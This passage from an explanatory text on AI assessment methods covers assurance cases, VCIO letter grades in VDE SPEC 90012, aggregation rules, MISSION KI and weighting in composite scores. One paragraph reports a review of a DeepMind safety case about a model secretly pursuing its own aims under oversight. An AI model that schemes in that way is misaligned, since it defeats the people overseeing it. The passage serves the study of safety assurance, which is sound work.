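The evidence in this example contradicts the sub-claim because the gap is seven points. Even if the gap were three points, a critic could challenge the assumption by showing that the company's past recruiters had underrated women.

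In their hiring example, Hauer and colleagues set the goal that the software should be fair enough to minimise the risk of lawsuits. This goal is questionable because a company might also reduce that risk by making discrimination harder to prove. But because the goal is stated at the top of the argument, a works council or a rejected applicant can see it and object. Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot settle how to define fairness and does not lead to a unique result. They suggest using it for other ethical requirements, but say that industry trials are needed to find out whether it suits them.

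Later work keeps the same basic parts. In the two-stage process described by Sabuncuoglu and colleagues, a team first agrees on its claims, then continuously collects evidence for them from test logs and existing documentation. In the FinBERT example, one claim is that the model's ratings are fair and accurate across regions. The model showed no significant differences on three fairness metrics, but it was right only 57 per cent of the time on Indian financial news, against 88 per cent in its original evaluation. The two data sets may differ in difficulty, so the comparison does not refute the claim, but it does show that the fairness metrics alone could not establish that the ratings are accurate.

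Kläs, Adler and colleagues, in *Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases*, divide the argument for safety-critical AI into two main claims. The first is that the system achieves a target value with a stated level of confidence, and the second is that its makers have reduced the risk as far as is practicable. If this division were applied to fairness, a supplier whose hiring software had a gap of 4.9 points would meet the five-point limit, but under the second claim it would still have to explain why it had not removed a rule that accounted for much of the gap.

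An assurance case can also go out of date. Hauer and colleagues include the sub-claim that nobody has published a new fairness metric that the developer should consider, which may stop being true at any time. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional assurance cases assume that the system and the evidence stay fairly stable and that people manage the changes, and AI systems that act with some independence challenge each of these assumptions. The paper recommends keeping track of events that would invalidate the argument. For the hiring software, retraining the ranking model would be one such event.

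### What each form makes easier to challenge

The catalogue makes omissions easier to challenge. It has fixed headings and a starting list of groups, so an assessor will notice if the supplier has written nothing about disability or has not tested the whole application. In an assurance case, a risk that nobody thought of leaves no blank section to show that it is missing. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of an argument about cyberattacks that considers only monetary harm. A reviewer has to think of the other kinds of harm without a list to prompt them.

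An assurance case makes the reasoning easier to challenge. In a catalogue, the supplier may list its measures and declare the criterion met without mentioning that the result depends on past recruiters' judgement. If this assumption is listed separately in an assurance case, a reviewer can ask for evidence to support it.

Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The argument assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a counterexample, because a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any skilled deception. They also found that the main claim did not define "severe harm" and that the argument did not explain why the remaining risks were acceptable. An explicit argument can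 still be weak, but its weaknesses are easier to find. A single round of review still took six people about four months of combined working time.

Reviewers also need to track objections. In an assurance case, an objection that would weaken or invalidate a claim is called a defeater. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard card that records who raised the objection, which part of the system it concerns, how the developer responded and what risk remains. They want developers to keep rejected objections too, because an auditor can learn as much from them as from accepted ones. They have tried the cards in two case studies but have not yet tested them with users.

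An assessor can combine the two forms. The catalogue's headings can help to find missing risks, and the overall assessment of each risk area can set out its claims, assumptions and evidence separately. The assessment of the hiring software would then list the seven-point gap next to the claim it contradicts, and the supplier would have to withdraw the claim or remove the rule.

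## Values, indicators and letter grades

VDE SPEC 90012 gives a product five letter grades, one each for transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. A company could use these grades to compare ten hiring products, whereas it would be unlikely to read ten written arguments. An assessor determines the grades by answering a fixed set of questions about the product and averaging the answers. The questions follow a model that the AI Ethics Impact Group published in 2020, but the averaging goes against the group's advice.

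### From transparency to a question about data

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) names its VCIO model after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general ethical concern, such as transparency. A criterion defines what would fulfil or violate the value. An assessor usually can't directly observe whether a system meets a criterion, so each criterion has several indicators, which are questions. The observables are the possible answers. Each describes something an assessor can check, and in VDE SPEC 90012 each has a level from A to G.

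One branch of the specification runs from transparency to the origin of the data:

| Level | Entry in VDE SPEC 90012 |
|---|---|
| Value | Transparency |
| Criterion T1 | Documentation of data sets |
| Indicator T1.1 | Is there documentation of where the data came from? |
| Observable A | Yes, structured datasheets with details of who collected the data, how they did so and how they handled it |
| Observable B | Yes, structured datasheets, but with some of this information missing |
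| Observable C | Yes, some of this information, but no structured datasheets |
| Observable D | Only general information about the origin |
| Observable G | No |

A datasheet here is a standard form for describing a data set. If the supplier of the hiring software bought 50,000 old CVs from a recruitment agency and recorded only the agency's name, it would probably earn a D. If the agency explained how it had collected the CVs and who had removed the names, the supplier could reach a C by keeping the explanation on file, or an A by entering all the details in a datasheet. Levels E and F have no description for this indicator, so the next level below D is G.

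Transparency has three more criteria, which cover the documentation of the AI system, how well people can understand it, and who outside the authorities has access to it. Together the four criteria have 12 indicators.

### A value judgement at every level

Deriving this table from the word "transparency" takes value judgements as well as logic. The AI Ethics Impact Group stresses that criteria do not follow deductively from values, nor indicators from criteria, nor observables from indicators. People have to make a new value judgement at each level and negotiate the details. Hauschke and Hildebrandt reproduce the group's passage on this in VDE SPEC 90012.

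The group illustrates the point with a lake. One criterion for its water quality is whether people can drink the water, and another is whether it supports the fish's food chain. The phosphate level is an indicator for both, but people who drink the water want a lower level than people who fish there. A chemist can't settle whose interest should come first by measuring the phosphate more accurately.

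The question about the origin of the data shows how much room there is for judgement. In the group's 2020 version, the best answer required comprehensive logs of all training and operating data, with version control. In the 2022 specification, it requires a detailed datasheet, and version control now counts towards accountability. A supplier with complete logs but no datasheets would have reached the top level in 2020 but could expect no more than a C in 2022. The results differ because the two versions reflect different priorities, not because either contains a mistake.

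The Fraunhofer catalogue leaves many such choices to the developer, who must justify them for the specific application. In VDE SPEC 90012, a group of experts made these choices once, for all products. This makes the results easier to compare, but a buyer who cares more about logs than datasheets has to check more than the letter grade to find out what the supplier has.

### A description that leaves out the risk

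The Fraunhofer procedure starts with the protection requirement, which has no equivalent in the specification. Hauschke and Hildebrandt describe a product independently of the risk it poses and set no minimum grade. A program that recommends songs and a program that ranks job applicants get the same levels for equally good documentation. Companies, users or authorities can then decide which grades to demand.

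The AI Ethics Impact Group designed its label to be used with a matrix that classifies uses of AI by how much harm a system could do and how far people depend on its decisions. People depend less on a decision if a human checks it, or if they can switch to another provider or challenge the result. The same recommendation algorithm would rank low for selecting clothing advertisements, higher for selecting job advertisements, and near the top for controlling access to medicines.

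The matrix has five classes. Systems in class 0 need no label, and class 4 is for situations in which nobody should use AI. For the classes in between, a regulator could set minimum grades, such as a B on every value for systems in class 2.

Because the grades are separate from the risk, a supplier can obtain them before it knows who will buy the product. The group gives the example of software that predicts whether convicted criminals will reoffend. The software would get the same grades whether it was used in a parole hearing or to plan support for people after their release, although a wrong prediction in the hearing could keep somebody in prison. VDE SPEC 90012 includes the grades but not the matrix, so a buyer who sees a C for fairness has to work out whether that is good enough.

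The levels also cannot ignore the system's use entirely. Indicator A3.2, under accountability, rates how much effort users need to understand and operate the system. The level is A if they need none and G if they need extended training and prior knowledge of the field. Software for radiologists would tend to get a poor rating because it requires medical knowledge, although most patients would want its users to be trained.

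### From answers to grades

A rule for combining several findings into one is an **aggregation** rule. The rule in VDE SPEC 90012 gives a special role to **anchor indicators**, which can decide a criterion on their own. Hauschke and Hildebrandt set out these steps:

1. The assessor chooses a level for each indicator. If the product contains several data sets or models, the worst one determines the level. If two indicators are alternative ways to reach the same aim, only the better one counts. The assessor may skip indicators that do not apply.
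2. A negative anchor is a necessary condition. If its level is G, the whole criterion gets a G and the calculation for that criterion ends.
3. A positive anchor is a sufficient condition. If its level is A, the whole criterion gets an A.
4. If no anchor has decided the matter, the assessor turns the letters into scores, from 0 for A to 6 for G, and takes the rounded mean. Anchors that did not decide the matter count like any other indicator.
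5. The assessor takes the rounded mean of the criteria to get the grade for the value. All criteria count equally, and there are no anchors at this level.

If a criterion has $n$ applicable indicators with scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, step 4 is

$$\text{criterion score} = \text{round}\left(\frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}\right)$$

Skipped indicators do not count towards $n$, so skipping a question neither helps nor harms a product directly, but it gives the remaining questions more weight. The human oversight criterion, for example, has five indicators, each of which applies to only one form of oversight. If people supervise a system that makes its own decisions, four are skipped. The fifth, on whether the supplier documents the decisions and allows changes afterwards, then determines the whole criterion, which is a third of the grade for accountability.

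One positive anchor is P2.1, which rates how anonymous the data are. If a developer can justify that a data set contains no personal data, the criterion for protecting personal data gets an A, whatever the levels of its other two indicators. Those indicators cover extracting personal data from the system and attacks on it, so the rule makes sense when the system holds no personal data. It would be wrong for hiring software trained on invented CVs, because the software processes real ones after launch.

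The calculation produces five grades, and the specification has no rule for merging them. A hiring product might get an A for reliability and a D for privacy, and a buyer who saw only the average on the label would not know this.

### What an average can hide

The effects of the rule are easiest to see with simple sets of answers:

| Levels of the indicators | Mean score | Grade for the criterion | Lowest level |
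|---|---|---|---|
| Seven As and a G | 0.75 | B | G |
| Seven As and a G, where the G is a negative anchor | Not used | G | G |
| One A and one G | 3 | D | G |
| Three As and one G | 1.5 | C | G |
| One A and two Gs, where the A is a positive anchor | Not used | A | G |
| Three As and one B | 0.25 | A or B | B |

The first row shows **compensation**, where good results in one place offset a bad result in another. A supplier who completely fails one question out of eight loses only one letter. If that question were a negative anchor, the same answers would lead to a G.

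The third and fourth rows differ only in how finely the subject is divided. A criterion with one A and one G gets a D. If the question that earned the A were split into three narrower ones and the product earned an A on each, the grade would be a C, although the product had not changed. A supplier can't affect the grade this way, because the specification fixes the questions, but whoever writes the questions can hardly avoid affecting it. The transparency grade has four criteria. The one on data sets has two questions, so each counts for an eighth of the grade, while the one on access has four, so each counts for a sixteenth. The specification does not state a reason for giving a question about the origin of the data twice the weight of one about access to it.

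Fairness is a broad value with three criteria. F1 covers fairness during development, F2 covers working conditions, including those in the supply chain, and F3 covers ecological sustainability. Sustainability was a separate value in the 2020 model. Moving it to fairness has some logic, since the Impact Group described it as a form of justice between generations, but most people who look up the fairness grade of hiring software want to know how the software treats applicants.

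Suppose a supplier has never analysed its training data for harmful bias, which is a G for indicator F1.6. It does everything else perfectly, and it trains its models in climate-positive data centres:

| Criterion | Levels of the indicators | Mean score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, fairness during development | Six As and a G | 0.86 | B |
| F2, working and supply chain conditions | All As | 0 | A |
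| F3, ecological sustainability | All As | 0 | A |
| Fairness as a whole | B, A and A | 0.33 | A |

With ordinary rounding, the software gets an A for fairness. Even if the supplier had a G for all seven indicators in F1, good results in the other two criteria would lift the fairness grade to a C.

The same thing can happen with privacy. Its first criterion has a single indicator, whether the organisation complies with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, and the only levels are A for yes and G for no. An organisation that broke the law but got an A for each of the other two criteria would have a mean of 2, which is a C for privacy. A negative anchor could not prevent this, because anchors work only within a criterion.

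The rule is much stricter about parts of a product. If the supplier documents one data set perfectly and another not at all, the worst one counts and indicator T1.1 gets a G. Good documentation of the model can still make up for that G. If all the other transparency indicators are at A, the first criterion gets a D and transparency as a whole gets a B, even though the origin of some of the training data is undocumented.

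### Rounding to which integer?

Hauschke and Hildebrandt write that the assessor rounds the mean "to the next integer", which could mean the nearest whole number or the next one up. Their only worked calculation, in which an A and a B average 0.5 and become a B, fits both readings. Three As and a B average 0.25, which becomes an A if rounded to the nearest whole number and a B if rounded up.

Under the second reading, a single B among the 12 indicators for transparency would rule out an A for the whole value. The supplier that never looked for bias would get a B for fairness instead of an A. Two competent assessors could therefore agree on every answer and still assign different labels. A sentence stating which reading is intended could remove the doubt.

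Rounding twice can also give products with the same number of As and Bs different grades, even if everyone rounds to the nearest number. For example, a product might have ten As and two Bs for transparency. If one B falls in each of the two criteria with two indicators, both criteria average 0.5 and round to B. The four criteria then also average 0.5, so transparency gets a B. If one B falls in each of the two criteria with four indicators, both average 0.25 and round to A, so transparency gets an A. An assessor could avoid this by rounding only once, at the end.

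### Letters are not measurements

The letters rank the answers but do not measure how far apart the answers are. Averaging them assumes that all steps between adjacent letters are equal. For the origin of the data, a supplier with gaps in its datasheets gets a B instead of an A, a difference of one point. A supplier with no documentation gets a G instead of the D it would get for general information, a difference of three points. The second difference may be three times as serious as the first, but that claim would need an argument.

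Even an indicator based on percentages can have unequal steps between grades. F3.1 rates the share of the data centres' electricity that comes from renewable sources. The thresholds for C, D, E and F are evenly spaced at 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent, but A and B both require at least 99 per cent and differ only in whether the data centres are also climate positive.

Unequal steps between letters can change which product ranks higher. Suppose one product has an A and an E, and another has two Ds. With the usual scores of 0 for A, 3 for D and 4 for E, their means are 2 and 3, so the first product gets a C and the second a D. Now suppose that falling from D to E is much worse than any earlier step, so that an E should score 8. The first product's mean rises to 4 and the second product now ranks higher, even though the letters are still in the same order.

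The median, the middle value when the levels are in order, avoids this assumption because it depends only on the order of the letters. But it can hide failures even more than the mean does. For example, the median of seven As and a G is A. The lowest level also depends only on the order, and in this example it is G, so the failure remains visible.

The AI Ethics Impact Group preferred a rule closer to this last option. It compared averaging to school marks, where a B in one mathematics test makes up for a D in another, and contrasted this with water quality ratings, where too much phosphate lowers the rating whatever the salt level. It recommended the second approach for AI because it saw the indicators as necessary conditions that can't replace each other. For example, if a developer checks a system for bias but does nothing about the bias it finds, the effect is the same as if it had never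 checked.

Under the group's proposal, experts would set the minimum level that each indicator must reach for every grade. A grade of B for transparency might require at least a B for the origin of the data but only a C for who can see the documentation. The group admitted that setting these minimums would need long negotiations and that suppliers would have little reason to improve an indicator beyond its minimum. It suggested adding a plus sign to the grade for products with several indicators above the minimum.

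Minimum requirements also become harder to meet as the number of indicators grows. If a product has an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting the minimum for each of 12 indicators, its chance of meeting all of them is

$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$$

Most products would then miss the grade because of one or two weak answers, and the label would not distinguish a small gap from general neglect. An average distinguishes the two, and every improvement raises a supplier's score. Hauschke belonged to the Impact Group and also helped write the specification, which adopts averaging without explaining the change. The negative anchors keep a little of the earlier idea.

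The group's original rule is better for a buyer who mainly worries that something important might be missing. With VDE SPEC 90012 as it is, that buyer should ask for the levels of the individual indicators. The supplier must have them anyway, and they would show the G for bias analysis.

### Principles and stricter anchors

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, extend the model in *Implementing AI ethics* by inserting principles between values and criteria, and call the result VPCIO. Hillerbrand had also belonged to the Impact Group. The three define a value as a desirable state and a principle as something that guides action. They argue that a value alone is too abstract to guide a developer, and that most AI ethics guidelines already consist mainly of principles.

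Their model has only three values: well-being, justice and understanding. Transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability, which are values in VDE SPEC 90012, become principles. One new branch starts with the value of well-being, followed by the principle of enhancing people's autonomy and the criterion of improving human decision-making. An indicator for that criterion is whether the system encourages users to make decisions.

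The branch was developed for a robot that searches for radioactive hazards before emergency crews enter an area. To reach level A, the robot's software would have to give the operator all the relevant information and make it as easy to choose another option as to accept a suggested one. These requirements are more concrete than "well-being", but an assessor would still have to judge which information was relevant.

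Martin and colleagues' changes to the anchors affect the grades more. In VDE SPEC 90012, a negative anchor takes effect only at G, but they argue that a level better than G can be unacceptable in some uses. In their example, an indicator on protecting a system against attacks gets a D if the developer has only partly defined its security measures. For the robot, they would require at least a C, so a D would count as a failure and the whole criterion would get a D.

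They then consider whether such a failure should also determine the grades further up. In an invented example, they work out both possibilities:

| Level of the model | Failure stays at the criterion | Failure carries upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion: robustness by design | D | D |
| Lower principle: robustness and reliability | C | D |
| Higher principle: preventing harm | B | D |
| Value: well-being | B | D |

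The middle column shows that each added level of averaging dilutes a bad result further. If each level averaged two items and the other item always had an A, a G would become a D, then a C, then a B. A rule that stops averaging from hiding serious failures is therefore more important in a model with more levels.

Martin and colleagues think the rule for combining results should depend on the product. They imagine that the robot detects 95 per cent of most people but only 50 per cent of people of colour. Since lives depend on detection, they find it reasonable to carry the failure up to the rating for justice. For an entertainment program that swaps faces in photographs and produces worse pictures when one face is darker, they consider it defensible to average the failure with the other results, provided that users can see the low rating for non-discrimination.

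This solves a problem, but it makes the grades depend on the risk of the use again. Two products with identical answers could get different letters if an assessor set different anchors for them. A buyer would need to know the anchors to compare the products, and the supplier would have an interest in arguing for lenient ones.

The fixed D also needs a correction. If the anchor failed at D and all the other indicators were at G, a fixed D would be a better grade than the average. A failed anchor should cap the grade at D but still let the other indicators lower it.

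### MISSION KI: first the need, then the grade

The MISSION KI standard combines letter grades with an analysis of what could go wrong. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) lists the standard's developers as VDE, Fraunhofer IAIS, the consultancy PwC Germany and two AI testing organisations, TÜV AI.Lab and the AI Quality & Testing Hub. When the consortium began in November 2023, it planned uniform standards as the basis for a voluntary German quality label, according to *MISSION KI* (2023) by acatech, the German academy of science and engineering, which ran the initiative.

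The finished standard is voluntary and covers systems below the high-risk threshold of the AI Act. It is meant mainly for start-ups and smaller companies. It could be applied to a program that recommends products in an online shop, but not to hiring software.

The procedure appears in *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The supplier first describes the use case, then carries out a protection needs analysis, which rates each requirement as high, moderate or low and can remove some of them. Reliability always remains, as in the Fraunhofer catalogue. Next, the supplier works through a VCIO catalogue with six quality dimensions: data quality and protection, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight, reliability, and AI-specific cybersecurity. The levels run only from A to D, where D means the system does not meet the requirement.

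The result is a pass or a fail. To pass, a system must reach a minimum combined rating for each criterion. This minimum depends on the criterion's protection need, and a high need requires an A. If the shop's program uses customers' purchase histories, the protection of personal data might have a high need. With a B for this criterion, the program would then fail the whole assessment, even if it explained its recommendations well.

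Requiring each criterion to reach its own minimum avoids some of the odd results of VDE SPEC 90012. Non-discrimination, for example, includes criteria on unjustified bias, accessibility and the participation of the people concerned. With separate minimums, an accessible website can't make up for biased recommendations. An older description further down the OECD entry applies the test to each of the six values rather than to each criterion, so the criteria within a value might still compensate for each other, depending on how the assessor combined them.

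The entry gives the minimum rating for a high protection need but not for a moderate one, and does not explain how to combine the indicators into a rating for the criterion. If the standard used rounded means, with scores from 0 for A to 3 for D, six As and a D would average 0.43 and round to an A. A criterion with a high protection need, which requires an A, could then pass even though the system did not meet one of its requirements at all. It would fail if the lowest indicator level determined the rating. Anyone who relies on a pass therefore needs to know which rule the assessor used.

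Suppliers can assess themselves, and outside validation is optional. A result applies only to the assessed version and becomes invalid if the purpose or conditions change or if somebody substantially modifies the system. The standard does not quantify the remaining risk, and the OECD describes the outcome as a plausibility check of the documented measures.

VDE now sells help with the procedure. *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a service in which VDE consultants guide the customer through the assessment and work with the customer to prepare the protection needs analysis and document the results. An organisation that advises a supplier on how to reach a grade is not in the best position to judge whether the supplier has reached it, so a cautious buyer would want a different assessor to check the result, even though the advice may well improve the product and its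 documentation.

### Down to the metrics

The fairness questions in VDE SPEC 90012, like those on robustness, mostly concern the steps a supplier has taken. The hiring software with the nine-point gap in invitation rates could get an A for indicator F1.5, which covers fairness metrics, if the supplier had developed several suitable metrics with the people affected, used them throughout the software's life and published them.

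QUAIDAL, a catalogue from the German security agency BSI, takes the breakdown further for one subject, the quality of training data. It first appeared as a German draft. It divides ten abstract quality criteria into concrete components of the data, assigns practical measures to these components, and ends with 143 metrics and methods. These cover the whole process, from collecting and cleaning the data to finding bias, protecting personal information and preparing for audits.

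According to heise online's *Data quality*, the BSI connects this work to the AI Act, which requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, representative, accurate and complete. Each of these words is about as vague as "transparent", so a supplier who wants to show that its data are representative needs a metric it can calculate.

For the hiring software, an assessor could compare the share of women in the training data with their share among real applicants. If the first assessor finds 31 and 44 per cent, a second who repeats the calculation should get the same figures. The two could easily disagree about whether a datasheet contains "detailed" information. Even with these figures, someone still has to decide whether a difference of 13 percentage points is too large, and whether to compare the training data with the people who apply now or with those who might apply if the company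 had treated women better in the past.

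## Reaching one judgement across dimensions

A company choosing hiring software may have letter grades for five values, or an assessor's conclusions about six dimensions, but it still has to decide whether to buy the product. That means judging how much a serious weakness in one dimension matters when the others look good. The Fraunhofer catalogue has a rule for this, which leads to a verdict of trustworthy or not trustworthy. Other schemes calculate a total score, and the choice of formula can change which system ranks first.

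### The Fraunhofer verdict rule

The assessor starts from the rating of the residual risks in each dimension, which is negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. Dimensions with a low protection requirement don't count. The rule that Poretschkin and colleagues give in the catalogue's last chapter works as follows:

1. If any remaining dimension has unacceptable residual risks, the application is not trustworthy.
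2. If the residual risks are negligible in every remaining dimension, the application is trustworthy.
3. In all other cases, the assessor examines whether the non-negligible risks result from conflicts between dimensions. If nobody can plausibly show that these risks are unavoidable for this reason, the application should not count as trustworthy.
4. If somebody can show this for all of them, and has justified which dimension took priority, the assessor may judge the application trustworthy and must explain the judgement in detail.

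The hiring software with the seven-point gap in invitation rates fails at the first step if the assessor rates its fairness risk as unacceptable, even if its results for security or data protection are excellent. The fourth step allows a positive verdict but does not require one, so an assessor who finds the priorities badly chosen can still refuse it.

### How an acceptable risk can block the verdict

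Suppose the supplier removes the rule about gaps in CVs and the difference in invitation rates falls to three points. The software now meets its five-point limit, but the verdict still depends on how the assessor classifies the remaining risk. If the assessor calls it negligible, the supplier has nothing more to show on fairness. If the assessor calls it non-negligible but acceptable, the supplier also has to show that it can't reduce the difference further without increasing a risk in another dimension. If better training data would reduce the difference without increasing any other risk, the software fails at the third step, even though it meets all its criteria and none of its risks is unacceptable.

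This is surprising, because a developer who has met every objective might expect to pass. An earlier chapter of the catalogue also describes the ideal outcome as an acceptable level of risk in every relevant dimension, and the final rule is stricter than that. Its advantage is that a supplier can't leave a risk in place merely because it is acceptable.

Under the Fraunhofer rule, the only valid excuse is a conflict between dimensions, and cost is not a dimension. A supplier who could make up the last three points only by spending millions on new data therefore cannot use the expense as an excuse. Kläs and colleagues ask instead whether the makers of a system have reduced its risks as far as is practicable, which lets a supplier argue that a further improvement would be absurdly expensive.

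Conflicts within a dimension are another difficulty. The loan model that met equalised odds had a 12-point gap in approval rates, and the bank could not close it without giving up equalised odds. Equalised odds and equal approval rates are both definitions of fairness, so the rule, read literally, does not excuse the gap, because no other dimension is involved. A sensible assessor would probably accept the bank's explanation anyway, but the catalogue would be clearer if it covered this case.

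Because the third step is hard to pass and the catalogue has no formula for the ratings, suppliers have a strong reason to argue that their remaining risks are negligible. The verdict on a decent but imperfect application may depend more on whether those risks are judged negligible than on anything in the final chapter, so the reasons given for that judgement deserve close attention.

### Conflicts in a credit decision

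Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate conflicts between dimensions with an application that assesses creditworthiness:

| Decision | What it can improve | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Use more information about each applicant | Reliability, through higher accuracy | Data protection and fairness |
| Require equal approval rates | Fairness | Reliability |
| Choose a model that experts can interpret | Transparency | Reliability |
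| Let people intervene, and give staff and customers more information | Autonomy and control, transparency | Security |

The first conflict arises when the developer chooses the input data. Shopping records might help to predict who will repay, but the bank would collect far more personal data. The records might also reveal an applicant's religion, so the choice also affects fairness.

Equal approval rates would force the bank to make mistakes in the two groups of 1,000 loan applicants in which 80 and 60 per cent would repay. A perfect model would approve 800 people in the first group and 600 in the second. To approve 700 in each, the bank would have to reject 100 people who would repay and approve 100 who would not, so one decision in ten would be wrong. Any other shared approval rate between 60 and 80 per cent also leads to 200 mistakes, and rates outside this range lead to more.

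These are mistakes only if the data correctly show who would repay. Poretschkin and colleagues describe the conflict as one between statistical parity and perfect prediction on an "unfair" data set. If the data set's records reflect loan officers' prejudices, part of the lost accuracy comes from no longer repeating those prejudices, and the calculation overstates the conflict between fairness and reliability.

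A developer who claims that a risk is unavoidable should show the results of all the models it tried. Suppose the bank's most accurate model makes the right decision for 86 per cent of applicants, but nobody can explain its decisions. The bank chooses an interpretable model that is right for 84 per cent, which means 40 more mistakes among 2,000 applicants. Poretschkin and colleagues think a loss of performance may be acceptable here after careful consideration, because credit is a sensitive use. But if the developer tried only one interpretable model, the assessor can't know whether a better one exists. If another interpretable model also reached 86 per cent, the bank could have avoided the 40 extra mistakes without giving up interpretability.

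The conflict between human control and security may also be smaller than it looks. If loan officers can overturn the application's decisions, a thief with an officer's password can approve loans. The bank could require a second officer to confirm large loans, which would keep the officers' control and remove much of the risk. The assessor should therefore not excuse the whole risk as an unavoidable result of human oversight.

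When two dimensions really conflict, the justification for prioritising one should take their protection requirements into account. Lending has a high protection requirement for fairness, so a bank with only a medium requirement for reliability could more easily defend losing a little accuracy to improve fairness than the reverse.

Poretschkin and colleagues also want the organisation that uses the application to have an authority that confirms the outcome and answers for the residual risks. They mention a proposal by the EU's expert group for an AI ethics review board, and ask organisations to consider the interests of all key stakeholders. This matters because the people who decide are often not the people at risk. A discriminatory lending model can damage the bank's reputation, but it can also deny customers loans, and a board made up only of bank employees may find the damage to the bank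 easier to imagine.

### Four ways to treat one bad result

The first step of the Fraunhofer rule is a **veto**, because one sufficiently bad result determines the overall judgement. A weighted average across dimensions is **compensatory**, like the averages within each value in VDE SPEC 90012, because good results can offset bad ones. A geometric mean is also compensatory, but it penalises uneven results. A profile reports each dimension separately, without a total.

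VDE SPEC 90012 presents its five grades as a profile, without combining them into an overall grade. The entry *AI Trust Standard & Label* in the OECD's catalogue of tools describes the five grades as the end result. *Evaluation methods and frameworks* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2024) mistakenly describes the specification as combining its ratings into one for the entire system.

To compare the four designs, suppose that somebody has scored two systems from 0 to 1 in six dimensions. System P gets 0.9 in five of them and 0.1 in the sixth, which might be data protection. System Q gets 0.7 in all six. If $s_i$ is the score in dimension $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, and the weights add up to 1, the two means are

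$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i s_i \qquad\qquad G = \prod_{i=1}^{6} s_i^{\,w_i}$$

With equal weights of one sixth, the results are:

| Rule | System P | System Q | Preferred system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.77 | 0.70 | P |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.70 | Q |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.70 | Q |
| Veto below 0.5 | Fails | Passes | Q |
| Profile | Five scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 | Six scores of 0.7 | The reader decides |

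A reader can't tell from the scores alone whether P is the better product. If the sixth score means that anybody can download the applicants' CVs, most people would reject P, and the arithmetic mean gives the wrong answer. But P may be the better product if the score means that the privacy notice is badly written, because the supplier can rewrite the notice in an afternoon.

The geometric mean is a weaker safeguard than the table suggests. If P's sixth score rose from 0.1 to 0.2, its geometric mean would be slightly above 0.70 and it would overtake Q, although 0.2 is still a very poor result. The reason is visible in the logarithm of the formula:

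$$\ln G = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \ln s_i$$

Taking the geometric mean amounts to taking a weighted average of the scores' logarithms, so good results still make up for bad ones. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) make this point about power means, the family that includes the geometric mean. Only a score of zero works like a veto, because it makes the whole product zero.

The minimum has the opposite fault, because it ignores every score except the lowest. A system with 0.7 in one dimension and 0.9 in the other five ties with Q, although it is better in most dimensions and worse in none. A veto avoids this if it is used only to exclude systems, but then somebody must set the floor. Of the original two systems, only Q passes with a floor of 0.5, both fail at 0.75, and both pass at 0.05.

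### What a weight means

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how to combine many measurements into one index. Its examples compare countries, but the same arithmetic applies to AI systems. In one example, the first country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures, and the second scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the geometric mean is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second.

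The handbook points out that the choice of rule also affects what people try to improve. Under the arithmetic mean with equal weights, adding one point to any score raises the overall result by the same amount. Under the geometric mean, the first country's overall result rises by 19 per cent if it raises one of its lowest scores from 1 to 2, while the second country's rises by only about 4 per cent if it raises a score from 6 to 7. Likewise, P's supplier would have much more reason to work on data protection if buyers compared geometric means.

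In a weighted average, weights work as exchange rates between dimensions, although most people understand them as statements of importance. If reliability has a weight of 0.3 and data protection 0.1, a gain of 0.1 in reliability makes up for a loss of 0.3 in data protection. A committee might agree that reliability is three times as important and still reject that exchange, especially if data protection is already poor.

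A weighted average also assumes that the improvement in one dimension needed to offset a loss in another doesn't depend on the scores for the remaining dimensions. The OECD handbook gives a counterexample from ecology, where several acidifying pollutants together harmed plants far more than the sum of their separate effects. Similar interactions are likely in AI systems. Poor transparency is a nuisance in fair hiring software, but in discriminatory software it may also hide the discrimination. Adding a fairness score to a transparency score doesn't account for this additional harm.

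Equal weights are also a choice of weights, so they do not avoid the problem. They can also count one fault twice, for example when poor resistance to adversarial examples lowers a system's scores for both reliability and security. The handbook warns against correcting this with statistics alone, because two measurements can be correlated and still concern different things.

There are several ways to choose weights, none of them neutral. In a budget allocation, experts distribute 100 points among the indicators. The handbook warns that they may give more points to whatever they think needs urgent action, rather than to what matters most. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare indicators in pairs and say how much more important one is than the other. The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each country the weights that maximise its score. If suppliers could choose weights this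 way without limits, P's supplier would put no weight on data protection and report a score of 0.9.

The handbook suggests that ordinary voters are the right experts to set the weights at the top of an index, such as those for the economy, society and the environment. A choice between fairness and accuracy in hiring is similarly political. Engineers can estimate how much of one the company must give up to get more of the other, but applicants have at least as good a claim as the engineers to say which they would prefer.

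The handbook shows how much depends on these choices by recalculating a United Nations index of technological achievement for 23 countries from the same data. With equal weights and an arithmetic mean, South Korea is fifth. Weights from the analytic hierarchy process move it up to second, because they favour high-technology exports and university enrolment. With equal weights and a geometric mean, South Korea is 16th.

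### Counting wins instead of adding scores

Researchers who study decisions with several criteria have developed rules that avoid exchange rates. One approach, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 18th-century work on voting, compares two options at a time and counts the criteria on which each is better. The weights then express importance, because each criterion adds its full weight to the option that is better on it, regardless of the margin.

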